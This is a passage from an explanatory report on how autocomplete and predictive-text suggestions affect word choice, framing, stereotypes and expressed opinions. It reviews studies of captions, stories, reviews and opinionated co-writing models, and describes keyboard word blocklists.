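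Everyday English does not explain the gap between chat models and base models well, since both answered the same kinds of prompts. Rozado suggests that tuning may amplify a mild lean in the training text, perhaps because the people who write and rate answers share certain cultural norms or guess what their employer wants. But he warns that base models often write incoherently, which makes any lean harder to detect. This difficulty in measurement could produce the gap even if tuning is neutral.

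Tuning can deliberately create a slant. Rozado included two politically slanted models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, and each used more of its own side's phrases, though RightwingGPT only slightly. All the models he tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the chat models of late 2026.

Companies rarely publish the instructions they give to raters. In September 2025, Politico reported that Apple had changed its guidelines for the raters who assess its AI. According to 9to5Mac's summary of the report, Apple had removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism" and added elections, vaccines, Gaza and diversity policies to a list of sensitive topics. Apple denied changing its overall approach but did not deny the specific edits. The report doesn't establish that any of these changes affected the iPhone's keyboard.

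Models may also add a frame where a human writer would not. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, none of them an opinionated model. In one example, the human summary said that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, while the machine-generated one used the phrase "growing scandal". Three OpenAI models labelled each summary as framed or not framed, and the researchers corrected the totals using 320 summaries that an expert had labelled.

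By this measure, the human writers framed about 53% of political news and 31% of health and science news. Nearly all the larger models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many exceeded it on health and science. Systems tuned on the BBC's own summaries framed roughly 8 to 19 percentage points less than their untuned counterparts, so further training can also reduce framing.

The correction keeps every system's rate between 16.3% and 77.8%, because it counts each summary labelled "framed" as 0.778 and every other summary as 0.163. Pastorino and Moosavi also recorded whether a frame was present but not which side it favoured, so a model could frame every story and still treat both parties alike.

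### Blocked words

Companies also stop their products from suggesting certain words, such as gendered pronouns, whatever the model predicts. In January 2018, a Google researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and Gmail's Smart Compose suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*, a Reuters report from that November, explains that the team tried several other remedies before it banned gendered pronouns. The ban affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have made a suggestion. Google told Mashable that it had dealt with the problem before it launched the feature in May 2018.

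This filter treats "him" and "her" alike. It is like a system in the tax example that suggests neither "estate" nor "death", so writers have to supply the word themselves and the split stays where it was. They lose a little convenience, and some may rephrase the sentence to avoid a pronoun. A filter that removes only one of two rival words changes the split. If a three-slot bar would show both names for the tax but the company blocks "death tax", writers see only "estate", and the 45% can fall to 36% again.

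Apple's choices are harder to interpret. The Daily Beast's *The Apple ‘Kill List’* (2013) tested misspellings of about 250,000 words on simulated iPhones. The spelling menu offered no correction for "abortiom", or for misspellings of "rape", "ammo" and "bullet". It also offered none for thousands of other words, bringing the total to more than 14,000, the vast majority of them technical or rare. A lack of storage space might explain why the rare words were missing, but the menu corrected "abomasum" (part of a cow's stomach), and an older version of the software had completed "abortion". Apple declined to comment. The test covered corrections to words that people had already tried to type, and did not cover autocorrect.

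Other companies have blocked political words too. NYU's *Banned* reports that GitHub Copilot, which completes computer code, came with a coded list of 1,170 words, including "liberal", "socialist", "Israel" and "Palestine" as well as offensive terms.

In November 2026, Reuters reported that an independent researcher had found a much larger list of phrases that the iPhone's keyboard doesn't suggest. He had noticed that swipe typing, or sliding a finger from letter to letter, had trouble with "white man" but not "black man". *Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing* (2026) counts 4,513 entries in the English list in iOS 27.0, and reports similar lists for 27 other languages and scripts. Most of the listed phrases can't be swiped either, but users can still type them letter by letter.

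Most entries concern sex, drugs, violence or vulgar language, according to *iPhone keyboard hides a list of phrases it won't suggest* (2026), which names the researcher as Derik Kauffman. The political ones include "dictator Trump", "Tibetan independence" and "NSA surveillance". When Reuters tried a small sample, swiping "United Ireland" often produced "United Iceland", and "Sleepy Joe", Donald Trump's nickname for Joe Biden, came out as "Sleepy hope". The English list has more than doubled since 2020, when it had about 1,700 entries.

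Apple told Reuters that the keyboard avoids suggestions that might be inappropriate or offensive. That could explain "dictator Trump" and "Sleepy Joe", which insult politicians from opposite parties. It explains less well "United Ireland", a constitutional aim that many people in Ireland support, or "white man" when the keyboard accepts "black man". Whether the list favours a side depends on which rival phrases Apple left off it. Kauffman has published the entries, so anyone can look up a phrase such as "Tibetan independence" and check whether the terms its opponents prefer are there too.

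## How do suggestions change word choice and length?

The clearest evidence on how single-word suggestions change a text comes from *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020), in which people wrote photo captions on a phone keyboard with and without suggestions. Earlier studies had compared one kind of suggestion with another, so they couldn't show whether single-word suggestions made any difference.

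### Captions with and without suggestions

The researchers recruited 111 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and excluded two who wrote very short captions such as "there is teniss". The other 109 each captioned 12 photographs, for a total of 1,308 captions. Most of the photographs showed outdoor activities or familiar scenes such as a train station. The researchers asked for specific, accurate and concise captions.

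Each person used each of three versions of the keyboard for four photographs. One version always showed three next-word suggestions, and another never showed any. The third showed them only when the model was confident, with the threshold set so that they would appear about half the time. The model was trained on other image captions and had no access to the photographs. Nobody had deliberately slanted it.

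The researchers compared captions written with and without suggestions by counting predictable words. A word is predictable if the system would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not the writer's keyboard was showing suggestions. Counting taps wouldn't have allowed this comparison, because people who see no suggestions can't tap any. If one person writes "a man riding a wave" by tapping every word and another types every letter, their captions get the same score. A difference in average scores therefore reflects the words people chose, not how they entered them.

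Typing errors could have distorted this measure, since a misspelt word never matches a suggestion. Of the 124 captions with errors, 73 came from the keyboard without suggestions. The researchers therefore corrected the spelling before they counted.

| Suggestions | Predictable words per caption | Unpredictable words per caption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 7.9 | 6.7 | 14.6 |
| Always shown | 8.3 | 5.6 | 13.9 |
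| Shown only when confident | 7.5 | 5.8 | 13.4 |

With suggestions always on, captions had 1.14 fewer unpredictable words than without them. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, is 0.68 to 1.60. With only high-confidence suggestions, captions had 0.86 fewer (0.46 to 1.27). Captions were also shorter, by 0.76 words with constant suggestions (0.18 to 1.36) and by 1.26 words with high-confidence ones (0.66 to 1.86). Captions written with constant suggestions had only 0.38 more predictable words, and the interval for that increase just includes zero. So people mainly used fewer unpredictable words, leaving out about one in six of those they would otherwise have written.

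After seeing these results, the researchers looked at which kinds of words were missing. Captions written with constant suggestions had, per caption, 0.30 fewer adjectives (0.15 to 0.45), including 0.14 fewer colour words (0.03 to 0.26). With confident suggestions, the clearer drop was in nouns, with 0.43 fewer per caption (0.21 to 0.65). Analyses chosen after seeing the data are more likely to pick up chance patterns, so these figures are weaker evidence than the main result.

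The researchers illustrate high and low predictability with two captions of the same photograph. The more predictable one is "a train pulling into a quaint train station". The other describes the train as old and brown and mentions a baby blue building beside the station, details that a reader might lose with more predictable wording.

The participants nevertheless liked the suggestions. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one without suggestions 20 times.

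### Substitution and skipping

Arnold and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In substitution, the writer accepts a suggested word in place of the one they would have chosen, such as "man" instead of "hitter". This makes the text more predictable but doesn't shorten it. In skipping, the writer leaves out a word because the system already offers the word after it. In the researchers' example, a writer is about to say that a tennis player is swinging his racket "on a green tennis court". After "a", the keyboard offers "tennis", and the writer accepts it, leaving out "green".

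To see how often this could happen, the researchers took the 436 captions that people had written without suggestions and looked for places where the model would have offered the word after next. They found 488 such places, in 299 of the captions (69%). "Red", "white" and "small" were among the words that writers might most often have skipped. In 41% of these places, the keyboard would also have offered the next word, so the writer could have tapped either.

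These are opportunities to skip a word, and the researchers did not observe anyone taking them. Skipping also seems to be only part of the explanation. Constant suggestions shortened captions by 0.76 words, and there were about 1.1 opportunities per caption, so writers would have had to take about two-thirds of them to produce that difference. Confident suggestions left only 228 opportunities, or about 0.5 per caption, yet shortened captions by 1.26 words. Skipping single words could not account for that even if writers had taken every opportunity.

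People may sometimes have dropped a whole detail, such as the number on a player's shirt. Suggestions may also interrupt the writer's thinking. Arnold and colleagues note that a suggestion appearing suddenly in an empty bar attracts attention and may displace the word the writer was about to produce. They say their explanations need further testing.

Saving effort can't fully explain the shorter captions either. If people had only wanted to type as little as possible, they would have written their shortest captions on the keyboard without suggestions, where they had to type every letter. They rated that keyboard about one point more tiring on seven-point scales of physical and mental effort, but still wrote their longest captions on it. Leaving out "green" saves six taps there, counting the space. It saves fewer on a keyboard that completes the word after a letter or two, so people have less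 reason to leave it out when suggestions are on. Effort is a better explanation for substitution, because "man" takes one tap when it is suggested, while "hitter" still takes at least two.

### What a missing word does to a political sentence

Suppose that someone intends to write this invented sentence: "The governor wants to deport some legal immigrants over alleged fraud." At three points, the keyboard might offer the word after the one the writer has in mind. Skipping one word gives one of these sentences:

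- The governor wants to deport legal immigrants over alleged fraud.
- The governor wants to deport some immigrants over alleged fraud.
- The governor wants to deport some legal immigrants over fraud.

Leaving out "some" makes the plan seem to cover legal immigrants in general and the governor look harsher. Leaving out "legal" removes the fact most likely to make readers object. Leaving out "alleged" makes the fraud seem established and the plan look more justified. The writer takes no side in any version, and the changes don't all favour the same side.

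Skipping a qualifier changes what this sentence claims, whereas replacing a word could change only its tone. If the writer accepted the suggestion "aliens" in place of "immigrants", the sentence would refer to much the same people with a colder term, which is close to equivalence framing.

Skipping can also remove a frame. In the earlier example of "Congress should repeal the", the keyboard offered "law", "tax" and "estate". A writer about to type "death tax" or "estate tax" might tap "tax" and leave out the first word. Either way, the sentence would become "Congress should repeal the tax", which contains neither side's name for the tax.

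All this is an inference from captions, and Arnold and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to persuasive writing, or even to descriptions longer than a sentence. A journalist would probably notice a missing "alleged" because omitting it risks a libel claim, whereas a caption writer loses little by omitting a colour. Someone sending a quick message has less reason to check. Suggestions could also add qualifiers. "Alleged" is common before "fraud" in news reports, so a keyboard trained on them might suggest it to a writer who hadn't thought of it.

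The effects may also be smaller on an ordinary phone than in the experiment. The experiment's model was trained only on captions, so it was unusually well suited to the task, and its top suggestion was right 46% of the time in testing. The system also asked 48 participants who had ignored the suggestions in a practice round to practise again and use them. The researchers do not claim that commercial keyboards have effects of this kind or size, though they suspect these keyboards already influence what people write.

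### Phrases compared with single words

Longer suggestions appear to change word choice more. In *On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition* (Arnold, Gajos and Kalai, 2016), 20 students each wrote four restaurant reviews of at least 70 words. For two reviews, the keyboard showed three single-word suggestions. For the other two, it also showed up to five more words under each suggestion. With both keyboards, tapping a suggestion repeatedly inserted the phrase one word at a time, so they differed only in how far ahead the writer could see. The model behind the suggestions was trained on Yelp reviews, and the researchers had not deliberately slanted it.

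When the keyboard suggested phrases, people inserted 45% of their words by tapping suggestions, compared with 28% when it suggested single words. Part of this increase came from people typing fewer of the suggested words by hand. But the text also changed. With phrase suggestions, 63% of the words in the reviews had been on offer when the writer entered them, compared with 51% with single-word suggestions.

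Participants said the phrases gave them ideas about what to say and how to say it, but many were generic or trite. They felt they were writing more in their own words when the suggestions were single words. Phrases didn't make them faster, because reading the suggestions took up the time they saved on typing. Independent raters found no significant difference in the quality of the reviews.

The sample was small, with only 61 reviews by 16 people after the researchers excluded 19 reviews in which more than 95% of the text came from suggestions. In his doctoral dissertation, *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content*, Arnold (2020) adds that people may have overused the phrases because the display was new to them, so the true effects are probably smaller.

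*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) found a similar pattern with longer suggestions in email. People answered emails on a phone without AI, with suggested sentences, or with whole replies written by the AI. Their emails were less varied with AI than without it, and whole replies reduced variety the most. Writers made no edits to 92% of the suggested sentences they accepted. Someone who accepts a whole sentence without editing it also accepts its framing, whereas someone who accepts one word at a time can still change the framing after each word.

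### Do suggestions always make texts shorter?

Unlike the captions, stories written with suggestions were not shorter. Baumler and Daumé, whose deliberately slanted models suggested single words, found that these stories were slightly longer in characters (*d* = 0.11). The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069), and they conclude that suggestions did not affect length. The evidence for a difference is probably even weaker than the *p*-value indicates, because the test treated 2,865 stories as independent although each participant wrote about seven.

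Baumler and Daumé note that this result disagrees with the caption experiment, and that they required at least 100 characters per story. A minimum length could hide the skipping of words, because a writer who leaves out one word may have to add another to reach the minimum. The tasks also differ, since a caption is finished once it describes the picture, while a writer inventing a story can keep going by following the next suggestion.

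People sometimes write much more when they receive suggestions. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) studied people writing prompts for an AI. On two interfaces designed to encourage longer prompts, people given suggestions wrote over 100 words more than people given none in an earlier experiment. On a standard interface, suggestions made no significant difference to length.

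Longer suggestions may also affect how much people write about each topic. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote 1.95 more words of their own on a topic for each suggestion they saw about it (1.79 to 2.11). The suggestions didn't necessarily cause this, since people who write more about a topic also tend to receive more suggestions about it.

Length is therefore a poor guide to changes in framing. If a writer loses "alleged" and gains "serious", the word count stays the same.

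### Predictability in newer models

Researchers have also used surprisal to measure how predictable the writing of newer models is. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ P(*w* | text so far), so less likely words have higher surprisal. With the invented probabilities used earlier, "estate" (0.05) has a surprisal of 4.3 bits and "death" (0.02) has 5.6. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found that the average surprisal of text written by language models was 6.51% lower than that of comparable human text.

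An uncommon word can be highly predictable in its context, as *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* points out, so predictable writing isn't necessarily plain. For example, "corpus" is rare in everyday English but almost certain after "habeas". The same can be true of a loaded political term.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured the perplexity of people's personal narratives before and after three language models rewrote them. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that a model is choosing between at each step. The original texts averaged 22.8. Rewriting reduced this to 17.7 with GPT-5.4, but only to 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4's reduction of 22.6% corresponds to a fall of about 8% in average surprisal, similar to the gap between human and model writing in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*.

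Both results concern whole texts that a model wrote or rewrote, so they don't show what happens when a person accepts or rejects each suggestion. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) provides more direct evidence, from an experiment in which 118 Indian and American participants wrote with or without inline AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian writers towards Western styles. A word to which a model assigns a high probability may be one that a particular group of writers would seldom choose.

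Arnold and colleagues expect suggestions to have more influence as predictions improve. They may be right, but greater accuracy could also reduce that influence, because substitution and skipping both happen only when the keyboard offers a different word from the one the writer had in mind.

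## Do writers accept suggestions that carry a value judgement?

Writers had little to disagree with when captioning photos. A person describing a tennis match may find the suggestion "ball" unhelpful, but is unlikely to object to it. Accepting "she" for a president changes who the text is about, and accepting "opposed" for a speaker at a housing meeting changes which side the speaker takes, so writers have more reason to refuse these suggestions.

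### Single words in short stories

Baumler and Daumé tested single words of this kind in their story experiment. The 414 participants wrote on their own phones, using a keyboard built for the study. They continued seven story openings, about a doctor, a new president, a wedding, a student, a detective's partner, a teacher and a town-hall meeting. Seventy-four people saw no suggestions. The other 340 saw up to three words at a time from Llama 2, a language model. For each story, the researchers told the model to suggest either words that fit a stereotype, such as "he" for a doctor, or words that defied one, such as "she". Each person got a mixture of the two, because an unbroken run of female doctors and presidents might have revealed what the study was about.

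A second language model then judged how each writer had described the character. Ten graduate students made 560 of the same judgements, and theirs mostly matched the model's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

In four of the openings, the writer could decide a character's gender. The table shows how often writers went against the stereotype, as a share of the stories that made the gender clear. The wedding opening named one partner as Joe or Sherry, so writers went against the stereotype there by making the other partner the same sex.

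| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions that fit the stereotype | Suggestions that defied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| President | 6% | 3% | 30% |
| Doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% |
| Joe's partner | 8% | 8% | 25% |
| Sherry's partner | 15% | 11% | 41% |

Suggestions that fit the stereotype made little difference, since most people already wrote that way. Suggestions that went against it had a large effect but never led a majority to write against the stereotype, even though they leaned the same way throughout the story. For the doctor and Sherry's partner, the stereotypical version was still more common, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

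The group without suggestions was small, so its percentages are rough. The 6% for presidents comes from three women and 44 men. Only two of the 29 people who wrote about Joe without suggestions gave him a male partner, which helps explain why the rise from 8% to 25% was not statistically significant.

Writers could also leave the character's gender out. The table omits those stories, but the published ratios, group sizes and effect sizes are enough to calculate how many there were. Without suggestions, 59% of all the president stories had a man, 4% had a woman and 36% didn't specify a gender. When the model suggested a woman, the figures were 35%, 15% and 50%. The share with a man fell by 24 percentage points, but the share with a woman rose by only 11, so many writers apparently responded to a suggestion they didn't want by leaving the gender out.

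The doctor stories changed in a different way. Without suggestions, 70% of them left the doctor's gender open. When the model suggested a woman, that fell to 55%, while the share with a woman rose from 4% to 20% and the share with a man hardly changed. The suggestions mostly added a detail that writers would have left out. Suggesting "estate" could similarly lead a writer who was going to type "the tax" to add the word, or it could lead one who was going to type "death tax" to write only "the tax".

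### How often did writers override the suggestions?

Writers were less likely to accept a suggested word if it gave a character a gender that went against the stereotype. The gap in acceptance between words that fit the stereotype and words that didn't was *d* = 0.48 for the detective's partner, 0.44 for the president and 0.18 for the doctor. If writers accepted between a fifth and a half of the suggested words that specified gender, these gaps would be roughly 19 to 24, 18 to 22 and 7 to 9 percentage points.

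The wedding stories had a similar gap. Writers rejected suggestions of a male partner for Joe more often than suggestions of a female partner for either Joe (*d* = 0.24) or Sherry (*d* = 0.60).

These comparisons may exaggerate how many people resisted. Suppose the keyboard offers "she" to two writers. One accepts it at once, which settles the character's gender. The other ignores it four times and finishes the story without mentioning gender. Half the writers accepted the suggestion, but the acceptance rate is one in five because it counts every offer. The statistical tests also treated one person's repeated choices as independent.

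Writers who reject a suggested word don't always reject what it implies. When the model suggested a woman as the detective's trustworthy partner, writers still chose a woman in 27.4% of overrides, perhaps because they preferred a different name. That share was only 12.9% when the partner was untrustworthy. Similarly, someone who ignores "estate" and types "inheritance" still avoids "death tax".

The researchers warned participants that relying entirely on suggestions might reduce their pay, and 28.5% of those who received suggestions saw a reminder after taking more than 90% of a story from them. Phones don't give such warnings, so people may accept more suggestions in everyday use. However, the participants were continuing someone else's story, often without a plan for it, which would have made them easier to influence.

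### Threatening presidents and unassertive students

Some of the model's suggestions were meant to make a president "threatening" and others to make one "benevolent", traits that are closer to a value judgement than a character's gender is. Of the 162 stories written with the "threatening" suggestions, eight (5%) had a threatening president, compared with 6% of the other 250 stories, so the suggestions had no visible effect.

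Writers were nearly as resistant in the teacher stories. They made Mr or Mrs Brown likable more often than repellent in every condition, even when the model suggested repellent traits. They were also less willing to accept words that would make Mrs Brown repellent than words that would make her likable (*d* = 0.42).

Suggestions that described a story's student as either "competitive" or "unassertive" changed how writers portrayed the student. The student was more unassertive in stories written with unassertive suggestions than in stories written without suggestions, whether the student was called John (*d* = 0.61) or Abby (*d* = 0.56). Competitive suggestions made Abby more competitive (*d* = 0.67) but had no significant effect on John, whom writers often made competitive anyway.

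Perhaps people accept a mild judgement more readily than a harsh one, but the openings also differ in other ways. The president story began "In the first 100 days, the new president was determined to focus", and most people would continue that with a policy rather than a threat. If a suggestion has to fit the sentence as well as the writer's opinion, writers should accept loaded terms more readily than they accepted "threatening" when the terms are grammatically and factually interchangeable, such as "estate" and "death" before "tax".

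### The town-hall meeting

The town-hall story is the closest of the seven to political writing. It began with a rowdy meeting about a new affordable housing development and broke off after "Rebecca said that" or "Thomas said that", where the writer took over. The model suggested words that would give the speaker either a liberal position, such as supporting the development because it would reduce homelessness, or a conservative one, such as opposing it because it would lower property values.

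Without suggestions, writers showed no significant preference for either position. Conservative suggestions reduced the number of stories in which Thomas was liberal (*d* = 0.51). The effect was nearly the same for Rebecca (*d* = 0.48), but there were fewer stories about her and the result fell just short of significance. Conservative suggestions also seemed to increase the number of stories in which Thomas was conservative (*d* = 0.45), though this result also fell just short of significance, and there was no clear increase for Rebecca (*d* = 0.20). Liberal suggestions made no significant difference to either character compared with no suggestions.

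Baumler and Daumé infer that people may find it harder to accept a conservative woman than a conservative man, and their participants did associate conservatism more with men. But only 34 people wrote about Rebecca without suggestions and only 40 about Thomas, and finding a significant effect for one and not the other doesn't show that the two effects differ. The study also didn't find that writers were more likely to reject the words that made Rebecca conservative than those that made Thomas conservative.

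The words that most often settled the speaker's position were "opposed" and "against" on the conservative side, and "provide", "help", "essential", "necessary" and "supported" on the liberal side. "Opposed" states a position without giving a reason, while "provide" and "help" usually introduce a benefit. A person who accepts "help" has therefore chosen a side and also started to frame the development around the people it would house. The study counted only the side, so it can't separate a change of frame from a change of stance.

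The writers were also describing the position of an invented character, Rebecca. Someone who opposes affordable housing can write that Rebecca supports it without being insincere, so writers probably accepted the suggestions more readily than they would have in a letter to their own council.

### What would a balanced model do?

Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a model suggested male and female characters equally often, only 25.5% of the detectives' partners whose gender was clear would be women. This is the average of the results for female suggestions, which produced 42% women, and male suggestions, which produced 9%. The same calculation gives about 16% for presidents and 28% for doctors.

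All three figures are well below half, but roughly double what people wrote without suggestions. A balanced model would therefore change the writers' own pattern without producing balanced stories. The estimate assumes each story gets only one kind of suggestion. A real suggestion bar could show "he" and "she" together, and the researchers suspect that suggestions against the stereotype would then be even less effective.

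For a political example, suppose that 80 of 100 people would write "estate tax" unaided and 20 would write "death tax". A balanced system suggests "estate" to half of each group and "death" to the other half. If one in five people switch when they see the other word, eight move from "estate" to "death" and two move the other way, leaving a split of 74 to 26. The majority's word becomes less common because more of its users see the alternative. It would become more common only if the minority switched more than four times as readily as the majority.

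If all 100 people were shown the suggestion "death", 64 would still write "estate" and 36 would write "death". For an even split, 30 of the 80 people who would otherwise write "estate" would have to switch.

These averages hide differences between individuals. An opponent of the tax who accepts "death" and ignores "estate", and a supporter who does the reverse, write the same texts as they would without suggestions, but with fewer taps. Only people with a weak preference or none change their wording. The stories provide some evidence for this. Participants who said their friends considered women more competent than men wrote more female detectives when the model suggested them than participants who said their friends held the opposite view (*d* = 0.56). Without suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly. The finding is based on 99 people, and a similar difference for doctors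 was only marginally significant.

Participants who rated their English as elementary overrode fewer suggestions than any other group. A keyboard that offers everyone the same slanted suggestions could therefore have the most influence on people writing in a second language, who may also be the least likely to recognise "death tax" as a partisan term.

### Phrases in reviews and job evaluations

Longer suggestions have shifted writing in both positive and negative directions. In their second experiment on restaurant reviews, Arnold and colleagues slanted the suggested phrases, and people wrote more positive reviews when the phrases leaned positive than when they leaned negative.

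The researchers made either positive or negative suggestions more likely throughout each review. They couldn't give every suggestion the same slant, because a complaint would look out of place in the middle of a positive sentence.

The study compared two slanted keyboards but had no group writing without suggestions. Suppose that reviews averaged 3.8 on a five-point scale of positivity with the positive keyboard and 3.4 with the negative one (invented figures). People writing unaided might have averaged 3.6, which would mean both keyboards had an effect, or 3.8, which would mean only the negative one did. The result shows that the slant of the suggestions affects what people write, but not how much an ordinary keyboard changes what they would have written unaided.

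Arnold and colleagues suggest two ways the phrases could influence what people write, even if they never tap one. A phrase such as "staff are super friendly" might remind the writer of a forgotten point, which they could then make in other words. The phrases might also serve as examples of what a review should sound like, so that a complaint feels out of place.

Advait Bhat and colleagues studied phrase suggestions in film reviews, using models they had slanted on purpose. According to Baumler and Daumé's summary of that work, reviews became more positive with a positive slant and more negative with a negative one. In a 2023 study, Bhat's team observed 14 amateur writers and found that they often took a word or an idea from a phrase even when they disagreed with the phrase as a whole. Fourteen people are too few to measure the size of an effect, but the observation helps explain how a slant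 can influence a writer who rejects most suggestions.

Suggested phrases can also overcome a gender stereotype, at least in some kinds of writing. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) had 672 people evaluate two applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John. The writing tool offered short phrases that the researchers had deliberately slanted. For Jennifer, the phrases stressed stereotypically male traits (such as analytical and ambitious), stereotypically female traits (such as supportive and empathetic), or neutral traits. For John, they were always neutral. Writers' descriptions of Jennifer moved towards whichever traits the tool suggested, and those who saw the male traits also rated her as more competent.

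The results for Jennifer and for the fictional presidents don't necessarily conflict. A writer can call Jennifer analytical without denying that she is supportive, and both are compliments. But a president in a short story is usually either "he" or "she", so a writer who accepts one pronoun rules out the other. Restaurant reviews are like the job evaluations, because a reviewer who hated the food can still accept a kind phrase about the staff.

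In political writing, a suggestion can replace the writer's wording or add to it. "Estate tax" and "death tax" are alternatives for the same place in a sentence. But a writer who supports a tax because it is fair can also accept a suggested phrase about paying for schools, which adds a second frame the writer didn't plan.

### Descriptions that state no opinion

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which judgement to promote. In their experiment with Indian and American writers, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha instead used inline suggestions that nobody had deliberately slanted. Baumler and Daumé report that Indian participants' descriptions of Indian festivals and foods became more generic or more exoticised when they wrote with these suggestions.

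Neither kind of description contains a claim that one culture is better than another. In an invented example, an Indian writer starts describing Diwali by naming the sweets her aunt makes, then accepts suggestions that turn it into "a vibrant festival of lights". The new wording suits a reader who has never heard of the festival, and it makes what she considers ordinary sound colourful. She has adopted an outsider's point of view without accepting any claim she would dispute.

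A test for stance would miss this change, because neither version takes a side. Political descriptions can change in the same way. Neither "struggling" nor "working-class" commits the writer to a policy, but calling a neighbourhood "struggling" presents it as a problem. Writers may be less alert to such words than to "opposed" or "threatening", because they don't express an obvious opinion that the writer could reject.

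The evidence from India is only a partial analogy, because writers there may have adopted the more generic wording partly because they thought the tool's suggestions reflected what an international reader would expect. The suggestions would still have influenced framing, but the effect might be weaker when people write to friends or a local newspaper.

### Single words, phrases and rival political terms

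Suggested phrases shifted reviews and job evaluations towards the suggested side, while writers of stories resisted single-word suggestions more when the words went against a stereotype. Baumler and Daumé consider it possible that length explains the difference, but they also point out that stereotypes are harder to change than opinions about a restaurant. The experiments also differ in task, topic and measure, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. That would require offering the same judgement as a single word to some writers and as a phrase to others.

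Still, there is good reason to expect phrases to carry more judgement than single words. In the first study by Arnold and colleagues, the phrases leaned positive, while the single words had no clear slant.

None of these experiments measured which of two rival political terms people wrote when the keyboard suggested one of them. They measured a character's position in the town-hall stories and how positive the text was in the reviews. An experiment on "estate tax" and "death tax" would have to suggest "estate" to some writers, "death" to others, and nothing to a third group, then count how many texts used each name and how many used neither.

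Until someone runs that experiment, the pronouns and names in the stories are the nearest substitute, because they are also alternatives for a single place in a sentence. Based on a comparison with writers who saw no suggestions, about one in nine of those who would not otherwise have written a female president did so when the model suggested one. The rate was about one in six for doctors and about three in ten for the detective's partner. The one-in-five rate assumed in the earlier tax examples falls within this range. The rate for political terms could differ, since people probably care more about a tax they support or oppose than about an invented detective.

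## Do suggestions change which arguments people make?

In the town-hall stories, the word "opposed" made Rebecca an opponent of the housing development but didn't give her a reason. Stating a reason usually takes at least a phrase, so researchers who study arguments use longer suggestions than a phone keyboard offers. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment of this kind, with 1,506 American adults.

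### Two assistants with opposite slants

Participants replied to a mock Reddit discussion with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. The researchers randomly assigned them to write without suggestions or with suggestions from an opinionated model, based on GPT-3, that favoured either the positive or the negative side. About 1.5 seconds after a writer paused, grey text began to appear at the cursor and grew to about two sentences. The writer could accept it word by word with the Tab key, ask for another suggestion or keep typing.

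Five hundred other people then judged whether each sentence in the posts presented social media as good, bad, both or neither. When two people judged the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. In posts written without suggestions, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. Positive suggestions made praise a reported 2.04 times as likely (1.83 to 2.30), and negative suggestions made criticism a reported 2.0 times as likely (1.79 to 2.24). These figures come from a logistic regression, so they probably apply to the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If so, praise rose from 28% of sentences to about 44%, and criticism from 38% to about 55%.

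Most participants didn't accept suggestions indiscriminately, even though they were paid and doing so might have helped them finish sooner. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and accepted 11.5% of sentences whole. About one in four participants accepted no suggestions. On a scale from −1 (every sentence critical) to 1 (every sentence positive), each slant in the suggestions moved the average post by about 0.29 points. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But accepting suggestions saves time, so the faster writers weren't necessarily more careless.

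The slant was visible from the first sentence and stayed roughly constant to the last. It should have grown if people were gradually persuaded by the suggestions. People who wrote alone tended to open with the benefits of social media and end with the harms, and people who wrote with either assistant followed the same order.

In a survey after the writing task, 45% of participants who had received positive suggestions said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had received none (*d* = 0.22). Negative suggestions moved answers the other way by a similar amount (*d* = 0.19). Later experiments with over 2,500 people, described in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, also tested attitudes on issues such as the death penalty.

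Few writers noticed the slant. Among people who disagreed with the suggestions, 30% said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with only 10% of people who agreed with them. The researchers had to estimate who agreed by asking people afterwards what they had thought beforehand, and the suggestions had slightly shifted those answers too.

### How a suggested argument enters the text

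In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and three colleagues looked for an explanation. They asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write on the same question with a similar tool, again slanted one way or the other. Straight afterwards, each participant watched a replay of the session with an interviewer, who paused it at moments such as when a suggestion appeared and asked what the participant had been thinking. The researchers also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The interviews are new evidence, but the reanalysis can't count as independent confirmation because it uses the same data.

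Bhat and colleagues derive a three-stage process from the interviews, starting when a suggestion draws the writer's attention. People often stop typing to plan the next sentence, and that is when the grey text appears. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one participant, a trained writer who tried typing faster to keep the suggestions away.

The session logs fit this account. People with suggestions accepted about 31% of their text from the model but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. They had a suggestion on screen for about 110 seconds. The researchers estimated, from the pauses of people writing alone, that those people would have had one on screen for only 72 seconds. They conclude that people with suggestions spent at least the difference, around 40 seconds, evaluating them.

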